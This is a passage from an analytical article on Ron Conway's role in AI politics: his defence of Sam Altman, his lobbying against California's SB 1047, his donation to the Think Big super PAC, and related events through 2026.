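The verdict also depends on which numbers one uses. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured to a team working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Four people who worked on or closely with that team said it got between 1% and 2%, which OpenAI disputes. Jan Leike, who led the team with Sutskever, saw the commercial success that Conway admires as part of the problem. He had warned board members after the release of GPT-4 that the company was putting product and revenue first and safety third.

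Several other investors shared Conway's view, telling Farrow and Marantz that Altman's critics were naive to expect anything else from a chief executive. Altman defended some of his conduct as "normal competitive business". That is a fair standard for most companies, but it is lower than the one Altman and his co-founders set when they created OpenAI as a nonprofit because they thought the technology was too dangerous for a normal business.

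### The podcast interviews

Conway gave two long podcast interviews in the spring of 2026, both to friendly hosts. On 25 March he appeared on Alt Capital's *Uncapped with Jack Altman*, hosted by Sam Altman's brother. The 41-minute conversation includes a segment of about four and a half minutes called "Going deep with OpenAI and Airbnb", followed by one called "Fighting for founders". According to the show's summary, Conway explains how a willingness to fight "in boardrooms or Washington" can change outcomes. The listed topics also include a state wealth tax and technology's role in politics, but none of the listed segments is about AI safety.

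In April he returned to The Social Radars, where the subject was the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank.

In an earlier episode of The Social Radars, from January 2025, Conway called himself and his colleagues "fearless advocates" for founders and said that they usually get into trouble only with people who treat founders unfairly. He said he steps in when he sees someone abusing a founder, and the more important the offender, the more he looks forward to it: "I can't wait to go get in their face."

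This helps to explain why Conway condemned OpenAI's board so quickly in 2023. The dispute was between a founder and some powerful people, and his rule in that situation is to side with the founder. The rule has helped many young entrepreneurs, but it gives him no way to tell when a founder is in the wrong or has become the more powerful party.

In the same interview he described AI as the latest in a series of industries, after semiconductors, computer hardware, software and the internet. He has made a career in nearly all of them. The SV Angel letter has a similar list of inventions, which suggests that he sees AI as one more wave, bigger than the others and good for the people who build it. He has seen four such waves arrive without catastrophe, which gives him some reason to be relaxed about a fifth. But in his quoted remarks he doesn't address the usual reason people fear AI, which is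 that they think it will be able to act on its own, unlike earlier technologies.

### Altman's later statements

By the autumn of 2026 Altman was talking about AI in a way that did not fit easily with Conway's defence of him. In September he backed a call by Dario Amodei, the head of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, to slow the development of the most advanced AI (Wheatley, *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, 2026). That same week Altman said that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves (Fortune, *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns*, 2026). He also said that the world was right to be afraid of AI's power and that a company's commitment to safety should not depend on what its rivals do (Constantin, *“The world is right to be afraid,” Sam Altman says*, 2026).

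If safety determines how fast OpenAI moves, the company may sometimes have to accept worse numbers, and Altman could then fail Conway's test while doing his job well. These are only statements, though, and the old board complained that it could not rely on what Altman told it.

In October Altman sounded closer to Conway again. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"* that Altman argued AI's benefits justify accepting some harm. This is a better version of the argument from numbers because Altman acknowledges harms to weigh against the benefits, but it leaves open how much harm is acceptable and who should decide.

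The sources consulted contain no comment by Conway on AI safety after April 2026, so it is unclear whether he would still describe people worried about AI as extremists now that Altman has said they have a point.

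## Conway's lobbying and political spending on AI law

In 2024 Conway lobbied against SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Just over a year later, Conway gave $500,000 to a super PAC in a network that works to stop states from regulating AI. Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections.

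On the bill he took the same side as OpenAI, but nothing in the sources consulted shows him acting on the company's behalf.

### What SB 1047 required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and more than $100 million to train, so it would have applied to a few rich companies and almost none of the startups Conway usually backs.

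Those companies would have had to test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, write and follow a safety plan, and be able to shut down any copy they controlled. These rules covered extreme dangers, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage. The bill would also have created CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups, according to *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office.

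The state attorney general could have sued a developer whose model caused a disaster if the developer had not taken "reasonable care" to prevent it. Reasonable care is the usual standard in negligence cases, and a developer that met it would not have been liable just because a criminal misused its model.

OpenAI, Google and Meta had already promised governments that they would do this kind of testing. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*, an opinion piece in a publication about AI politics, argued that the bill would simply have made those promises binding. That is mostly right, but the change would have been significant, because a company can quietly drop a voluntary promise, but not a legal requirement, when a rival is about to release a better model.

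### Supporters and opponents

The bill's opponents included OpenAI, Meta, Google, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Y Combinator, which Garry Tan ran by then. Local News Matters (2024) reported that more than 130 startup founders signed a letter warning that the bill's vague language could "kill California tech". The state Senate had passed it 32 to 1 in May.

The bill's supporters included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. Elon Musk also endorsed it, though he said the decision was a tough call. Anthropic had pressed for changes, and after Wiener made some of them, it told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", Pluribus News reported. A YouGov poll cited by Fortune (2024) found that nearly 80% of voters nationally supported the bill, though most of them probably knew little about it.

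OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate AI because different rules in every state would be confusing. In 2023, Altman had asked the US Senate for a federal agency to oversee advanced models, and Farrow and Marantz point out that SB 1047 contained measures resembling those he had proposed. Wanting a national regulator is consistent with opposing a state one, but Congress was not close to creating a national regulator, so in practice the choice was between California's rules and no binding rules.

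Another objection concerned open-source models, which anyone can download and alter. Roll Call (2024) featured this argument prominently in its account of the fight. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor who had founded an AI startup, said that one provision would devastate the open-source community. Transformer replied that the provision explicitly exempted open-source technology. Li's fear was exaggerated, since the shutdown rule applied only to copies the developer controlled. But a company that lets the public download a model gives up most of its means of preventing misuse, and the threat of a lawsuit would have made releasing one riskier.

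Some of the opposition's arguments were inaccurate. Y Combinator claimed that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse of their software, which Wiener called "categorically false". An early draft of the bill did threaten people with perjury charges, but only for lying to the state about their safety measures.

### What Conway did

Farrow and Marantz report in one sentence that Conway lobbied political leaders, including Nancy Pelosi and Newsom, to kill the bill. They don't say when the conversations took place, what Conway said in them, or whether anyone had asked him to get involved.

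An earlier news article, *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (2024), supports part of the claim. The article, which a blog reposted without a byline, lists Conway among the wealthy investors who fought the bill, alongside Tan and Marc Andreessen. It describes him as a fixture in San Francisco politics who had supported both Newsom and Wiener, so in fighting Wiener's bill he was opposing a politician he had backed.

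The article does not mention any conversation with Pelosi, so The New Yorker is the only source for that detail. It is easy to believe, given their lunch on the day Altman was fired.

Conway's only quoted comment on SB 1047 came after the veto, when he promised to work with Newsom on "a responsible and safe AI regulatory framework". This is milder than his remark about "fatalistic extremists" two years later, but people are often conciliatory when they have just won. The sources consulted contain no argument by Conway against any particular part of the bill, so it is unclear whether he objected to the liability, to the testing, or to a state regulating AI at all.

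### Pelosi's opposition

Pelosi opposed the bill in an open letter in August 2024, calling it "well-intentioned but ill informed", KQED reported. Wiener answered that he was only asking the companies to do the safety testing they had "repeatedly and publicly committed to perform".

It was unusual for Nancy Pelosi, a former Speaker of the House, to attack a state bill by Scott Wiener, a fellow Democrat from San Francisco. Some people suspected that she wanted to weaken Wiener, who was expected to run for her seat and might have faced her daughter. Pelosi told KQED that these people "don't know what they're talking about" and that her position had nothing to do with elections.

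Conway's lobbying may also explain Nancy Pelosi's opposition to SB 1047, but she probably would have known the industry's views without him. She represented San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, and other members of Congress from the region had opposed the bill before she did. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Newsom and personally urged state lawmakers to vote no. Ro Khanna and Anna Eshoo, who represented districts in Silicon Valley, also opposed it.

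Conway may have encouraged Pelosi or given her arguments. No source shows that he changed her mind.

### Why Newsom vetoed the bill

Newsom's official reason, given in his veto message, was that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large AI system without considering whether anyone was using it in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data. He thought this could give the public a false sense of security.

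This argument has some merit. A small model that helps decide who gets medical treatment can do a lot of harm, and SB 1047 would not have covered it. But the bill was mainly meant to address catastrophes like a biological attack, where the danger comes from what the model can do. A rule about high-risk settings would not help much there, because terrorists would not report what they were doing.

The official reason is also hard to accept as the whole story because in September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, Wiener's successor bill, which singles out large models in much the same way. The biggest difference is that SB 53 mainly requires companies to disclose their safety practices and doesn't create the liability they fought in 2024.

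Shortly before he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom said it was one of those rare bills where the outcome "depends on who the last person on the call was", and on how persuasive they were, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills*. Taken literally, the remark would make a well-connected lobbyist like Conway extremely important. But Newsom may have been joking, and nobody has reported who the last caller was.

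Conway was one of several technology figures with a good claim on Newsom's attention. He gave more than $100,000 to Newsom's campaign against the 2021 attempt to recall him, as did more than half a dozen other technology executives and investors, including Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, is godfather to Newsom's oldest child. Newsom had been friendly with the industry since he was a city official in the 1990s, and Google's founders were guests at his wedding.

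According to the same article, Facebook and Google also spent nearly $800,000 together in the first half of 2024 lobbying the state on SB 1047 and dozens of other policies. Andreessen Horowitz hired Jason Kinney, a lobbyist close to Newsom.

Catie Stewart, a political consultant who used to work for Wiener, gave Conway the most weight. In *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort*, she said it is difficult to take on "people like a Ron Conway". She thought a governor with presidential ambitions would be scared of angering technology donors. But she was using Conway as an example of such donors, and her explanation would work almost as well without him.

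Kim-Mai Cutler, an investor active in San Francisco politics, offered a reason unrelated to donors. California relies heavily on income tax from rich residents, so the state budget rises and falls with the fortunes of technology companies. Cutler thought Newsom was unlikely to sign a bill with such organised industry opposition. Newsom had already vetoed a bill requiring human operators in driverless trucks, which technology companies also disliked, and he vetoed a second version the same weekend as SB 1047. The article ranks the AI veto among his least surprising decisions of the year.

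Newsom would probably have vetoed SB 1047 even if Conway had stayed out of it. Conway added a trusted voice to a campaign that already had plenty of money, support from several members of Congress and a sympathetic governor. He may have made the decisive phone call, but showing that would require a witness or a phone log.

### Whether Conway was acting for OpenAI

Farrow and Marantz mention Conway's lobbying immediately after describing OpenAI's campaign against the bill. They report that the company opposed the bill openly and made threats in private, and quote a legislative aide who saw "increasingly cunning, deceptive behavior from OpenAI" over the year. Neither their article nor any other source consulted says that Conway was part of this campaign, though a reader could easily infer it from the order of the passage.

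OpenAI had obvious reasons to want his help, and he had shown in November 2023 that he would go to great lengths for Altman. But Conway also had his own reasons to oppose SB 1047. Founders hated the bill and grilled Wiener about it at a Y Combinator event in July 2024, where Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google's AI laboratory, turned up unannounced to attack it. Conway has spent decades taking founders' side in disputes, and he would probably have opposed the bill even if he had never met Altman.

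His reported stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic don't settle the question either. If he was only protecting his portfolio, he still had to choose between OpenAI, which wanted a veto, and Anthropic, which by August leaned towards wanting the bill signed. He took OpenAI's position, which most of his friends in the industry shared.

Evidence that two people wanted the same thing falls well short of showing that one worked for the other. E-mails or texts between Conway and OpenAI about the bill could show coordination, just as trial exhibits revealed Altman's discussions with Microsoft in 2023, but nobody has published any such messages.

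### The successor bill

After the veto, Newsom set up a working group to propose "common sense guardrails", with Fei-Fei Li among its leaders. Supporters of SB 1047 complained that he had put an opponent of the bill in charge. Li answered that it would be strange to exclude the people building AI.

Wiener introduced SB 53 in 2025. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state, and it protects employees who are whistleblowers. In *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers*, Zeff (2025) contrasts it with his 2024 bill, SB 1047, which would have made companies liable for harm. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047.

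Farrow and Marantz report that while the legislature was considering SB 53, OpenAI subpoenaed Nathan Calvin, a lawyer who had helped write the bill, demanding all his private communications about it. Other supporters of the bill received subpoenas too. OpenAI said the subpoena to Calvin was a normal part of its legal dispute with Musk and that it was looking for evidence that Musk was secretly funding its critics. There is no sign that Conway was involved.

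The sources consulted contain no statement by Conway on SB 53, so it is unclear whether he supported, opposed or ignored it. He had promised to help Newsom write a responsible framework, and SB 53 is the closest thing to one that Newsom has signed.

According to Follow the Crypto, a database of political spending, Conway gave $100,000 to Newsom's federal fundraising committee on 18 June 2025, three months before Newsom signed the bill. He also gave $27,000 to a fundraising committee for Lofgren and smaller sums to Khanna, both of whom opposed SB 1047. These donations are weak evidence that he was rewarding politicians for their positions on AI law, because he gave to dozens of other Democrats the same year and had supported Newsom long before anyone proposed regulating AI.

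### The $500,000 gift to Think Big

Conway's clearest intervention in AI politics was a $500,000 donation to Think Big, a super PAC affiliated with Leading the Future. He made it three weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, on 21 October 2025 according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a database built from election filings.

Leading the Future is the main committee in a network that supports candidates friendly to the AI industry and opposes those who want stricter rules. It funds Think Big, which backs Democrats, and American Mission, which backs Republicans. The network wants a single set of federal rules that would override stronger state rules, including SB 53 if the federal law were broad enough.

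Press accounts have usually described Conway as a donor to Leading the Future itself. Fortune (2025) listed him among the super PAC's supporters when it launched in August 2025, and the Washington news site NOTUS later named him as one of its main donors, based on the super PAC's own statement. But Leading the Future's official filing for 2025, the *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), does not list him as a contributor. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) also does not include him among the super PAC's top donors through the end of March 2026.

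NOTUS reported that Think Big had taken in $5.5 million by the end of 2025, with $5 million from Leading the Future and $500,000 from Conway. The Federal Election Commission's *PAC Table 3a* (2026) lists the same total. Leading the Future made its first transfer to Think Big on 15 December, so Conway was the committee's only reported donor for about eight weeks before that.

He may have chosen Think Big because it supports Democrats, though this is a guess based on his break with Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC, a year earlier. *Tech billionaire Ron Conway blindsided by crypto allies* (Gerut, 2024) reports that he cut ties with Fairshake in August 2024 after it decided to back the Republican running against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio. Leading the Future copied Fairshake's structure and shares a strategist with it. By giving directly to the Democratic committee, Conway could support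 the same kind of campaign without funding Republicans.

His gift was small by the network's standards. The disclosed donations in Citation Needed's database look like this:

| Donor | Amount | Committee |
|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen | $25 million | Leading the Future |
| Ben Horowitz | $25 million | Leading the Future |
| Greg Brockman | $12.5 million | Leading the Future |
| Anna Brockman | $12.5 million | Leading the Future |
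| Ron Conway | $500,000 | Think Big |
| Perplexity | $100,000 | Leading the Future |

Conway therefore supplied less than 1% of the money. The network itself gives a larger total, announcing that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million by April 2026 (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026). The network includes a nonprofit, Build American AI, that does not have to name its donors, so election filings would not show a gift from Conway to that group. There is no evidence that he made one.

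Brockman is OpenAI's president, and he and his wife gave fifty times as much as Conway. Farrow and Marantz report that he has committed $50 million in all. OpenAI says it does not contribute to super PACs of this kind. Both men gave their own money, so neither gift breaks that policy. Still, the policy does little to separate OpenAI from the network, since the company's president is one of the network's largest donors. Conway has no position at OpenAI, so his gift is even weaker evidence than Brockman's of what the company wants.

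In 2025, Conway gave more than $2 million to a super PAC that helps Democrats win House seats, four times what he gave to Think Big, so AI was not his main political cause.

### What Think Big did with the money

Think Big had spent $18.8 million on campaigning by 1 December 2026, according to Transformer's *Think Big* (2026). It spent $8.2 million of that opposing Alex Bores, a New York state assemblyman running for Congress who had written one of the first state AI safety laws. It spent the rest supporting other Democrats.

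Conway had no disclosed role in choosing Bores as a target. He donated before Think Big had much of a record, as it spent only about $118,000 in all of 2025. But Leading the Future had announced its purpose at its launch, so he must have known broadly what his money would fund. By October 2026, Leading the Future had given Think Big $24.5 million, and Conway's $500,000 had fallen to about 2% of Think Big's total funding. He has no second gift to Think Big on record.

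Fortune (2026) looked at 35 elections and concluded that AI companies had received very little in return for their political spending by June 2026. Groups that favour AI safety rules had by then spent nearly $28 million, compared with $22 million from the industry-funded Leading the Future and its allies.

### Wiener's election to Congress

In November 2026 San Francisco voters elected Wiener to succeed Pelosi in the House. He defeated Connie Chan, a city supervisor whom Pelosi had endorsed, according to CBS News' *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi*. Zhou and Gilman (2026) report in *Scott Wiener’s experience, money, head start put Connie Chan in a hole* that Wiener's side spent at least $18 million and Chan's $5 million.

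Some investors who fought SB 1047, including Garry Tan, still supported its author, Wiener. The cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen also supported him. The Intercept (2026) explains that both men had long backed Wiener's efforts to get more housing built and were now more concerned about a proposed state tax on billionaires.

Conway had supported Wiener in the past, but he was close to Pelosi, who wanted Chan to win. His recorded federal donations for 2025 include none to Wiener or his rivals, and Think Big reported no spending on the race. None of the sources consulted reports that he took a side in 2026.
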